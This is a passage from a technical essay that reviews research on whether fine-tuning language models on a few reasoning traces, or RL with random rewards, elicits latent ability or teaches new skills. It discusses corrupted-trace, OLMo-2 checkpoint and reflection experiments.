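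I think both views are right, because the line between elicitation and new learning can be useful without being a natural boundary. Where to draw it depends on who will have access to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues define what a model possesses in terms of prompts, which suits a model that people can only send messages to. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the definition should allow some fine-tuning too.

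But an ability can take little training to add even if it wasn't latent in the base model. Training s1 took less than half an hour, which doesn't settle whether it elicited an old ability or taught a new one. The hard part was building the teacher, and anyone who can get its traces benefits from that work with little effort. If those traces taught the student something new, a developer who considered only what the base model already knew would have underestimated what other people could soon train it to do.

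## Do the traces teach facts or a way of working?

If a small set of traces only brings out what a model already knows, errors in the traces should do little harm as long as their form is right. The s1 result fits this, since the student improved even though nearly half of its training traces failed an automatic check. Researchers have tested the idea more directly by damaging either the facts in a set of traces or the order of their steps, then training a new student on each damaged set.

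### Damaging the facts and damaging the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, reported in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same model that LIMO and s1 used, on 4,618 correct solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, generated for mathematics problems. This is roughly five times as many examples as LIMO or s1 used, so the results may not apply to a few hundred traces.

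Li and colleagues damaged the content in three ways. They trained on an equal number of solutions that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits at random (which produces lines like "1+1=3"), and removed reflection phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". To damage the structure, they had another language model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning checked itself, turned back or changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from the traces of other problems, but left the tidy solution at the end of each trace unchanged.

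The averages below cover MATH500, the 2024 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier contest) and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

| Training traces | Share changed (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | – | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 100 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Digits replaced at random | 20 / 50 / 70 / 100 | 30.0 / 36.7 / 30.0 / 0.0 | 64.5 / 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
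| Reflection words removed | 20 / 50 / 100 | 33.3 / 36.7 / 33.3 | 62.3 / 65.9 / 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33 / 67 / 100 | 33.3 / 26.7 / 23.3 | 62.3 / 57.2 / 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33 / 67 / 100 | 23.3 / 26.7 / 13.3 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 49.5 |
| Steps replaced from other problems | 33 / 67 / 100 | 33.3 / 20.0 / 10.0 | 63.7 / 52.0 / 44.5 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on correct traces raised the base model's average score by about 12 points, from 54.2. (They report a base average of 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2.) Fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers produced about three quarters of that gain, as did fine-tuning on traces without any reflection words. Shuffling every step removed most of the gain, and replacing every step with one from another problem left the model worse than before fine-tuning.

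Models trained on shuffled traces still wrote like reasoning models. When Li and colleagues shuffled every step, the model's AIME responses averaged 18,054 tokens, compared with 13,088 after training on ordered traces. More than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on traces with borrowed steps would produce a "Case 2" without a Case 1. The deletion results are harder to interpret because those models also learned to write less. When every step was deleted from the traces, AIME responses shrank to 620 tokens.

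### How far "structure, not content" holds

Li and colleagues' results don't support the sharp contrast in their paper's original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters". Changing a third of the steps did about as little harm as making all the final answers wrong, and randomising every digit, which is a change to the content, did the most damage.

How often the right digit appears helps explain why randomising 70% of the digits did so little harm and randomising 100% did so much. If 70% of the digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these proportions exactly would still favour the right digit. Real traces are messier, because a calculation may also start from corrupted numbers, but they still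 contain the right facts. When every digit is random, all digits appear equally often, and the student learns to write numbers at random.

The final version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), omits both the subtitle and the result for fully random digits. Li and colleagues also state there that they trained in a single run, so small differences mean little. For example, removing 20% of the reflection words lowered the average more than removing all of them, and three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points the model lost by training on wrong answers. The losses from heavy shuffling and replacement are much larger, and they grow as more is shuffled or replaced.

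How much a missing step matters also depends on the teacher. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on traces with 10%, 20% or 30% of the steps deleted at random. The deletions hurt students trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b far more than students trained on traces from R1. Deleting 20% of R1's steps even raised the student's score on BeyondAIME, another mathematics test, by a relative 5%. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that the middle of a trace contains many redundant steps, and that trimming them helps once the student is reasonably competent. A student can apparently do without a step if nothing later depends on it.

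### Smaller sets and other model families

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen base models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on reasoning traces that reached wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they compared training on 594 wrong-answer solutions from a larger Gemma model with training on the same number of its correct-answer solutions or of human-written ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on the wrong-answer solutions, 38% after the correct-answer ones and 29% after the human-written ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59%, 58% and 39%, respectively.

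Chandra and colleagues read ten of the wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten correct-answer solutions, four had fundamental flaws. They then had the larger Gemma model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. After training on these alone, Gemma-2-2B solved 8% of MATH500, compared with 12% before any fine-tuning and 23% after training on correct-answer solutions. Fine-tuning can evidently work when the traces contain errors, but only if some of the reasoning is sound.

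Correct answers also mattered more on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Before fine-tuning, none of the models could do this without examples in the prompt. Correct-answer traces raised their scores to between 34% and 38%, and wrong-answer traces to between 16% and 21%. This gap is consistent with elicitation, since a model with less existing ability should depend more on what the traces contain. Another possible explanation is that failed attempts contain less worth learning, because Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations.

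Chandra and colleagues suggest that flawed model-written solutions can beat correct human ones partly because a model's wording is closer to what the student would write. When they told the larger Gemma model to paraphrase the human solutions, keeping them correct and adding no details, Gemma-2-9B's score on MATH500 rose from 30% to 37%. The mathematics was meant to stay the same, so the wording probably made the difference.

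Errors did much more harm in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, where the student was the weaker OLMo-2-1B. The researchers inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and usually carried the error through to the answer. As the share of damaged solutions rose to 100%, the student's average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. GSM8K solutions are short, so one mistake affects a larger share of the example than it would in a long QwQ trace.

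Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy back to about 60% at every level of damage. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on only eight three-line traces of false sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26". After reinforcement learning, it reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for a model that skipped supervised fine-tuning. Eight false sums can't have taught it to add, which fits the researchers' view that supervised examples mainly teach the form of an answer. The exact scores are unreliable, though, since eight correct sums led to only 60.9%.

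### Does tolerance of errors mean the skill was latent?

If a model does well after training on traces with wrong numbers, it probably didn't get its facts from the traces. But it may still have learned its way of working from them. For example, a pupil who already knows the times tables could learn long division from worked examples full of multiplication mistakes.

The same thing happens in models with no pretrained knowledge to elicit. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from random weights on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, a step-by-step record of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and the resulting path. The model trained on these examples solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. A model trained with each maze paired with the search record of a different maze solved 83.3%, and one trained without search records solved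 10.0%.

The model learned a new skill from traces that had no connection to the problems they accompanied, so learning from traces with bad content isn't by itself evidence that a model already had the skill. It is less clear why the irrelevant traces helped. Mixing a small share of them into a correct set made the model worse, and performance recovered only when they became common. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning.

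Irrelevant traces don't always help, though. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. On problems no longer than those in training, a model trained with traces from other problems reached 82% accuracy, while one trained without traces reached 88%. On longer problems, both models did little better than a program that always answers zero.

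Partly scrambled traces worked much better. Puduppully and colleagues jumbled the opening sentences of each training trace, about a fifth of its text. The model trained on these traces solved 84% of problems that needed 20 operations, although its training problems needed at most 15. A model trained on clean traces solved 83%, and one trained without traces solved 18%. None of the scrambled-trace model's written solutions passed the checker, because it had also learned to reproduce the jumbled openings. It had still learned a procedure that worked on longer problems than those in its training traces.

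These models were trained on far more examples than LIMO or s1, so 800 traces may still be too few to teach a procedure from scratch. But given these results, the fact that training on wrong answers does no harm is no longer evidence for elicitation.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, separated facts from procedure in another way, using traces from which a model could learn almost no mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on long traces about the Countdown game, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. With 20,480 long traces about real mathematics problems, the score was 66.0%, and with only the final write-ups from those traces, it was 17.0%.

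A number game can't teach the theorems that an AIME problem needs, so more than half of the gain from mathematics traces was possible without teaching those theorems. A habit of trying something, checking it and backing up probably carried over. The base model may have had that habit already or learned it from the game. The same traces raised another pretrained model, InternLM2.5-20B, only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME. Researchers can test more directly whether a procedure is new by restricting distillation to problems the student could already solve, or by looking for new mechanisms in the student's activations.

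### Copying the surface of reasoning

A student may also copy the style of its teacher's reasoning without learning when to use it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested for this in 14 models: R1, DeepSeek's V3, six students distilled from R1, and six corresponding instruction-tuned models as baselines.

Hu and colleagues tested whether each model wrote more on problems that took people longer. For arithmetic, logic and everyday causal reasoning problems, they correlated the logarithm of the model's token count with the logarithm of human response time. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 on average for the baselines and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the baselines. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students learned to write at length without learning when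 length was useful.

The students' average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the baselines, so that conclusion is too strong if it means they gained nothing. Matching human response times is also different from reasoning well. Many of the problems were easy, and a model can check an easy sum five times and still get it right. The students were DeepSeek's own distilled models, trained on far more than a few hundred traces. Still, the study shows that a student can get better answers from long reasoning without learning to adjust its effort to the problem as the teacher does.

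Puduppully and colleagues found a similar gap in what looked like planning. They trained their model on traces that calculated only the quantities needed for the answer, and it almost always did the same on ordinary test problems. When they changed only which quantity each problem asked for, the model usually handled the change, but it was more likely to calculate quantities that only the original question required. Part of its apparent planning was following the usual chain of calculations to the end.

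This kind of copying may be an early stage of learning. Ren and colleagues tracked their students over eight passes through the mathematics traces. At first, responses became much longer, and the students kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, responses became shorter as accuracy improved, and correct ones contained more checking. Weaker students trained on the same traces tended to keep writing long answers and improved little or got worse.

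## Does the gain depend on what the base model already knows?

If fine-tuning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, as the LIMO hypothesis holds, the same traces should help a well-prepared model a great deal and a poorly prepared one very little. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues' number-game traces raised one pretrained model's AIME score by 27 points and another's by less than one. But a well-prepared model may also learn faster, in which case it would gain more even if the traces taught it something new.

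### The same traces on weaker models

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same 800 examples. Both models have 32 billion weights and the same architecture, but the newer one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the newer model scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME and 95.6% on MATH500, while the older one, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, scored 9.2% and 65.2%.

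These are final scores, but the hypothesis is about gains. On AIME, the newer model gained 46.8 points, while the older one gained at most 9.2, even if it started from zero. On MATH500, the older model could have gained more than the newer one, which already scored 79.4% before fine-tuning and gained only 16.2 points. AIME also measures a weak model's progress poorly, because the model can become much more reliable at each step and still fail almost every problem.

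We also can't tell from this comparison which part of the newer model's preparation made the difference. It may have learned more theorems, or been trained on more text in which someone checks and corrects their own reasoning. The difference could also come from the chat assistant tuning, which Alibaba did separately for each model.

Model size has a similar effect. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models on the 800 examples, AIME accuracy rose with model size, from 2.5% at 3 billion weights to 68.3% at 72 billion. Most of that rise occurred between 3 and 32 billion weights, and the 72-billion model did slightly worse on MATH500 than the 32-billion one.

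In 2025, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reported a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 29 traces from DeepSeek's R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance. The same method gave the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights small gains or made them worse, even though their validation loss improved. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text it didn't train on, so the small models had learned something general about the text of the traces, but it didn't help them solve problems. They may have become better at predicting the common phrases in a trace but not the few tokens on which a solution depends.

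Small models can learn from traces if they get enough of them. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on OpenThoughts3, a far larger collection, substantially improved both models in mathematics and science and also helped with programming. So the 29-trace result concerns how much a model gains from a few examples. The 32-billion-weight model may already have had the ability, or it may have needed fewer examples to learn it.

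### Rewards decided by a coin toss

One way to separate the two readings is to train a model without indicating which answers are right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each problem, and each response had an independent 50% chance of earning a reward. Training then made the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely. Other researchers had already been surprised to find that random rewards could improve some models at mathematics.

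Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards contain no information about correctness. Imagine running the training twice with the same random draws but with two different answer keys. Training never consults the key, so both runs produce the same responses, the same coin tosses and the same changes to the weights. The final model is identical whichever key is the right one. In their notation,

I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

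where R is the reward, C is whether the response was correct, H is the training history and X is the problem. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other.

A model could improve under these conditions even though the average push on its weights is zero, at least before the optimiser rescales it. The average is zero because, for any four responses, each pattern of rewards is exactly as likely as its reverse, which pushes the weights in the opposite direction. But the weights still drift during a single training run, and where they can drift depends on what the model tends to write. Mao and colleagues suggest that if a model already produces useful behaviour some of the time, some runs will happen to make that behaviour more common.

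They use this to measure what they call reachability, the best average score that a model can reach from its current state with a given kind of training:

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A of E[J(A_B(θ₀))].

Here θ₀ is the model's starting weights, J is its test score, B is the training budget, and A ranges over the permitted training procedures. E is the average over the randomness in training, and "sup" is the highest value that any permitted procedure can reach or approach. If the permitted procedures are those that never use an answer key, they include random-reward training, so the best possible mean gain without correct answers is at least as large as the mean gain from random-reward training.

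The definition uses the mean because picking the best of several runs requires checking their answers against the key. Choosing one of eight runs can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but even one bit is enough to choose a good model over a useless one.

### Dormant, receptive and autodidactic stages

Mao and colleagues applied this method to OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies from throughout its training. They took 25 copies from pretraining, which ran to 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from mid-training, which added up to 50 billion more. They trained each copy for 500 updates on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, then tested it on 200 others. They did this four times per copy with rewards for correct answers and eight times with random rewards. The table gives the average gain and the best final score for seven of the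 copies, calculated from the published scores of individual runs.

| Copy of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before (%) | Correct rewards: mean gain (points) | Correct rewards: best run (%) | Random rewards: mean gain (points) | Random rewards: best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | +0.4 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5 | +1.8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
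| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | +27.6 | 55.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5 | +79.5 | 90.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5 | +85.9 | 100.0 | +26.8 | 77.5 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0 | +80.4 | 100.0 | −11.8 | 20.0 |
| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5 | +78.9 | 100.0 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Mao and colleagues divide this history into three stages. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and neither rewards for correct answers nor random rewards help it. Later it becomes "receptive", when rewards for correct answers produce large gains but random rewards still have little effect. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, and some runs with random rewards also reach high scores.

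The change from dormant to receptive is the more convincing part. The copies at 462 and 839 billion tokens had the same accuracy before reinforcement learning, yet the later one gained about 26 points more on average from the same training. The extra pretraining prepared the model in some way that its score didn't reflect. How ready a model is also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards barely improved arithmetic, but it raised accuracy from 3% to about 97% on questions about invented people and cities whose facts were in the prompt.

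The evidence for the autodidactic stage looks much weaker when judged by averages. Random rewards raised the mean score by more than ten points for only three of the 12 mid-training copies, and lowered it for four. Across all 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, the mean gain was 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pretraining. Mid-training mainly widened the range of outcomes. Fifteen of those 96 runs finished at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 runs on pretraining copies.

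In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score rose or fell by more than ten points in half of the 32 runs and reached 68.5% in one, but the mean fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. When they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens, the score didn't change by more than ten points in any run. A reminder of the task seems enough to change a model's mathematical behaviour, but not to improve it reliably.

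The pattern may extend to supervised fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues took copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its training and fine-tuned them on full worked answers and on the same answers with every number masked. Full answers began to help at earlier points, while masked answers had their strongest effect later. This resembles the three stages and fits the idea that a well-prepared model can benefit from the form of a solution alone. The comparison is only qualitative because it uses the best scores and lacks results for individual runs.

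### Two models trained on identical responses

A stronger model writes better responses, so it may improve more simply because it trains on better material. Mao and colleagues tested this with two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each copy write responses to 500 problems, then trained both copies separately on each set of responses. Within each set, both copies received the same text and the same random draws. They ran each combination 16 times.

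| Model that wrote the responses | Model that trained on them | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

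When the mid-trained model was trained on responses from the pretraining model, most of its average gain came from one outlier run, which raised its score from 13.5% to 80.0%. The pretraining model's best run on the same responses raised its score from 2.5% to 9.5%. Without the outlier, the mid-trained model's mean gain drops from 4.5 points to 0.4, and its median final score, 11.5%, was below where it started. The pretraining model gained more in nine of the 16 matched pairs.

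The results on the mid-trained model's own responses are better evidence. There the mid-trained learner gained 10.7 points more on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 19.0). But only one of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues planned in advance was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. It showed that the mid-trained model's score changed more, counting losses as well as gains.

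The scoring causes a deeper problem because the pretraining model often answered a question and then invented another, and the automatic grader could pick up a number from the second question. When Mao and colleagues graded only the text before any new question, the pretraining model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-trained model's rose only to 14.5%. Under this grading, random rewards lowered the pretraining model's score to between 21% and 29%, depending on the responses, and raised the mid-trained model's to between 38% and 39%.

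So the model that supposedly couldn't do the arithmetic could do much of it, and the trained model performed about as well as the other had before training. Some of the improvement under random rewards may therefore come from answering in a format the grader can read. That would still be elicitation, but of a trivial kind, and very different from solving the competition mathematics in LIMO. The experiment still shows that the same training data can affect two models differently, so the quality of the training responses can't be the whole explanation.

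### Models with fully known pretraining data

OLMo-2's mid-training added school word problems much like those in the test, but it also introduced many other changes, so we can't tell which of them prepared the model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with a known number of arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning steps were also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

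Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share didn't rise on problems of the lengths covered in pretraining, although the model became more reliable on a single attempt. It rose by as much as 42 points on longer problems when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, a few of which the model could already solve. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the model almost never solved, helped much less.

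In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the model knew about a setting before reinforcement learning. They pretrained all the models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. From another setting, such as teachers in a school, they included only the simplest, two-operation problems, and they changed how common these were in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length from both settings. If the second setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to handle it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations.

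This is close to what the LIMO hypothesis predicts. The model needed some knowledge of the new setting, but it could carry over its practice at long problems from the other setting. One percent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million, roughly twenty times as much text as the s1 training set. The result also doesn't mean that 1,000 traces would fail where reinforcement learning did, since a teacher's traces would at least show the model what to do in the unfamiliar setting.

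With the same total computation, a model given both mid-training and reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one given only reinforcement learning. The mid-training data in this experiment came from the edge of the model's ability, so it probably gave reinforcement learning more successes to reward.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how pretraining affects later gains. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on artificial reasoning traces and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicted the games, was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement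 learning, roughly in line with the number of pretraining tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text.

Shen and colleagues measured the model's preparation first and used it to predict the result, as a fair test of the LIMO hypothesis requires. But their measure, pretraining loss, is very general. It doesn't identify the particular knowledge a puzzle requires, and a low loss could equally mean that the model learns quickly.

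On easy puzzles in these experiments, reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model more likely to play moves it already preferred, while on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had almost never played. Both kinds of gain depended on pretraining, so a gain can depend on earlier knowledge without being elicitation in the strict sense.

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (ICML 2026) analyses a mathematical model of pretraining and later training that suggests why a small set of examples might be enough. In this model, varied and well-balanced pretraining data creates hidden abilities that later training can activate. Supervised fine-tuning works best with a few carefully chosen, difficult examples, because too many can damage the structure built up in pretraining. Reinforcement learning,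 by contrast, keeps benefiting from more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard. The case for fine-tuning on a few difficult examples matches how Ye and colleagues chose their data, but it is harder to reconcile with the stronger results of DeepSeek's model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

### Memorised tests and faster learners

Memorised test problems could also make a base model look well prepared. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 months after the 2024 AIME, so its training data could have included the exam. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that found signs of such contamination in Qwen2.5. In that work, training with random rewards gave no lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, while training with correct rewards did. If the newer Qwen model had seen the AIME answers and the older one hadn't, fine-tuning might have helped only the newer one to recall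 them. Recall can't explain all of the gains, because the first LIMO model still scored 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which took place after the model's release. Mao and colleagues also generated their own arithmetic problems, so OLMo-2 is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But contamination may have exaggerated the gap between the two Qwen models on the 2024 exam, so newer tests deserve more weight.

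Better models may simply learn faster, and this possibility is harder to rule out. An experienced pianist can learn a piece in an afternoon that would take a beginner months. Earlier training explains the speed, but the pianist still didn't know the piece that morning. Similarly, a model that has read a lot of mathematics might need only a few traces to learn a way of working it had never used.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that the 32-billion-parameter model also improved when fine-tuning could change only a tiny number of parameters, so it didn't need its extra capacity to store new material. This doesn't show that the model already knew the material, because a model might learn more from each example without storing more. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) found that, with the training data held fixed, larger models can improve with changes to fewer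 parameters. We would also expect this if larger models had better building blocks for learning something new.

But size can't be the only factor. The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models differed greatly on AIME after the same fine-tuning, and the copies of OLMo-2 were all the same size. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* reports that Qwen2.5 models need about a tenth as many parameters changed as Llama 3 models to reach the same performance. A model's training data evidently matters, whether it supplied the ability or only made the ability easier to learn.

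Comparing tasks within one model gives some evidence that differences in gain aren't just due to some models learning faster in general. At 462 billion tokens, the same copy of OLMo-2 learned to answer questions about invented people almost perfectly but made little progress in arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues' models learned long problems only in a setting they had already seen. A model that simply learned fast should have done well at both. This suggests that specific knowledge matters, although OLMo-2's two tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

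A direct test would be to pretrain models of several sizes on data that excludes a known skill, then fine-tune them all on a few traces that use it. If only the larger models learned the skill, faster learning alone could produce the pattern that *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to latent ability. Zhang and colleagues controlled pretraining in this way, but their models all had 100 million weights, and they used reinforcement learning instead of a teacher's traces.

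## Did pretraining already contain reflection and long reasoning?

If fine-tuning only elicits a way of reasoning the model already has, the base model should sometimes produce reflection, meaning text that casts doubt on or corrects the model's earlier reasoning. Researchers find reflection in pretrained models, though rarely, and in some models it may come from worked solutions that developers had already added to the training data.

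### Errors planted in a chain of thought

Pretrained models seldom reflect unprompted, so in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI created situations that called for reflection. They tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo-2, with 7, 13 or 32 billion weights. All came from the main stage of pretraining, before any mid-training.

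In one setting, which the researchers call situational reflection, the model read a question and a worked solution with a mistake in it. For school word problems, another language model turned the correct solution into a short program, introduced an error, such as a wrong arithmetic operation or a missing step, and turned the program back into prose. The researchers kept the result only if the final answer changed. They then added "Wait," to the flawed solution and had the model continue. Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same trick to keep s1 reasoning. In the other setting, self-reflection, the flawed solution was the model's own. The researchers used only questions that every checkpoint of the same model size had got wrong.

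The six datasets covered word problems, logic puzzles, short programs and trivia, which made 240 pairs of dataset and checkpoint. The models showed situational reflection in 231 pairs and self-reflection in 154. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model continued a logic problem with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after 198 billion tokens of pretraining.

But a total of 154 pairs shows very little about how often a model corrects itself, because one corrected answer was enough for a pair to count. One of the word-problem datasets has 8,223 flawed solutions, so a model that recovers from only one in 2,000 of them would still have about a 98% chance of at least one success. The self-reflection sets are much smaller, at 41 to 988 questions, and harder by design, which partly explains the lower count.

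The definition of reflection is also broad. Shah and colleagues treat every correct answer as reflection, and call it implicit if the model never mentions an error. A model that ignores the flawed solution and remembers the answer to a trivia question would qualify. Their count of explicit reflection is stricter and relies on a classifier. In hand-labelled samples, the classifier was right at least 95% of the time when it reported reflection, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the real cases.

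The trend over pretraining is more informative than the counts. Across the six situational datasets, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining computation averaged 0.76, and explicit reflection also increased. Part of the gain in accuracy must be general improvement, since a model that is better at arithmetic will recover from more arithmetic mistakes. When the models had to correct their own errors, the correlation between computation and accuracy was weaker, averaging about 0.36 and ranging from 0.09 to 0.69, while the correlation between computation and the rate of explicit reflection averaged about 0.72. Further pretraining increased how often the models wrote that something was wrong more consistently than it improved their ability to fix it.

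To test how much of this was due to the word "Wait,", Shah and colleagues repeated one test without it, and again with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest with no trigger and highest with the admission. With "Wait," alone, the models did about as well as with the admission when they went on to reflect explicitly, and about as well as with no trigger when they didn't. So the pretrained models could often repair a solution once something drew attention to the mistake, but otherwise they tended to follow it. Given a flawed solution, they usually assigned a higher probability to the matching wrong answer than to the right one, although this gap shrank during pretraining and almost closed for some of the largest checkpoints.

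This is decent evidence that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue a correction. Deciding when to start one is a separate skill, and in these experiments the researchers mostly made that decision for the model by adding the trigger.

### Spontaneous reflection

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a pretrained model reflects without a trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500, compared with almost 100% for a version distilled from R1. When they had the pretrained model continue the distilled model's solutions from just before the word "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time.

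Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model had a latent capacity for reflection, and they found that its internal activations differed between contexts that led to reflection and contexts that didn't. But the inserted text accounts for much of the reflection. In one of their examples, the distilled model writes "wait" just after dividing by zero. A good text predictor should predict an objection there, particularly after a page of someone thinking aloud. The experiment shows that the pretrained model can sometimes recognise when to doubt another model's solution, but its own solutions may rarely reach such points.

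Larger base models reflect more readily. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on 500 competition problems and found that nearly all of them already showed reflection. One was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, using reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's report had presented reflection as emerging during that training, and described an "aha moment". But one of DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers already includes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking".

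They counted a problem if at least one of eight answers contained reflection, which is another low bar. To limit false positives, they required both a keyword list and a second language model to detect the reflection. Keywords alone would have counted a solution that said to increase a number "and check again", which is a step in a search procedure rather than reflection.

Reinforcement learning still made R1-Zero's correct answers about eight times as long as its base model's, and made reflection more frequent. Liu and colleagues then drew 100 answers from R1-Zero for each problem on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these problems, however, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. A phrase like "let me check" in a base model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model can check its work.

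### Where the model could have read it

Ordinary mathematical text seems to contain little reflection. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had a language model search 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages about mathematics. Backtracking (abandoning a failing approach) and verification (checking a result) were both infrequent. Still, a rare pattern can appear many times in trillions of tokens, and OLMo-2's early checkpoints must have learned their "Wait" from something in their training data. Shah and colleagues were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in models trained on natural web text, and they leave open where in the data it came from.

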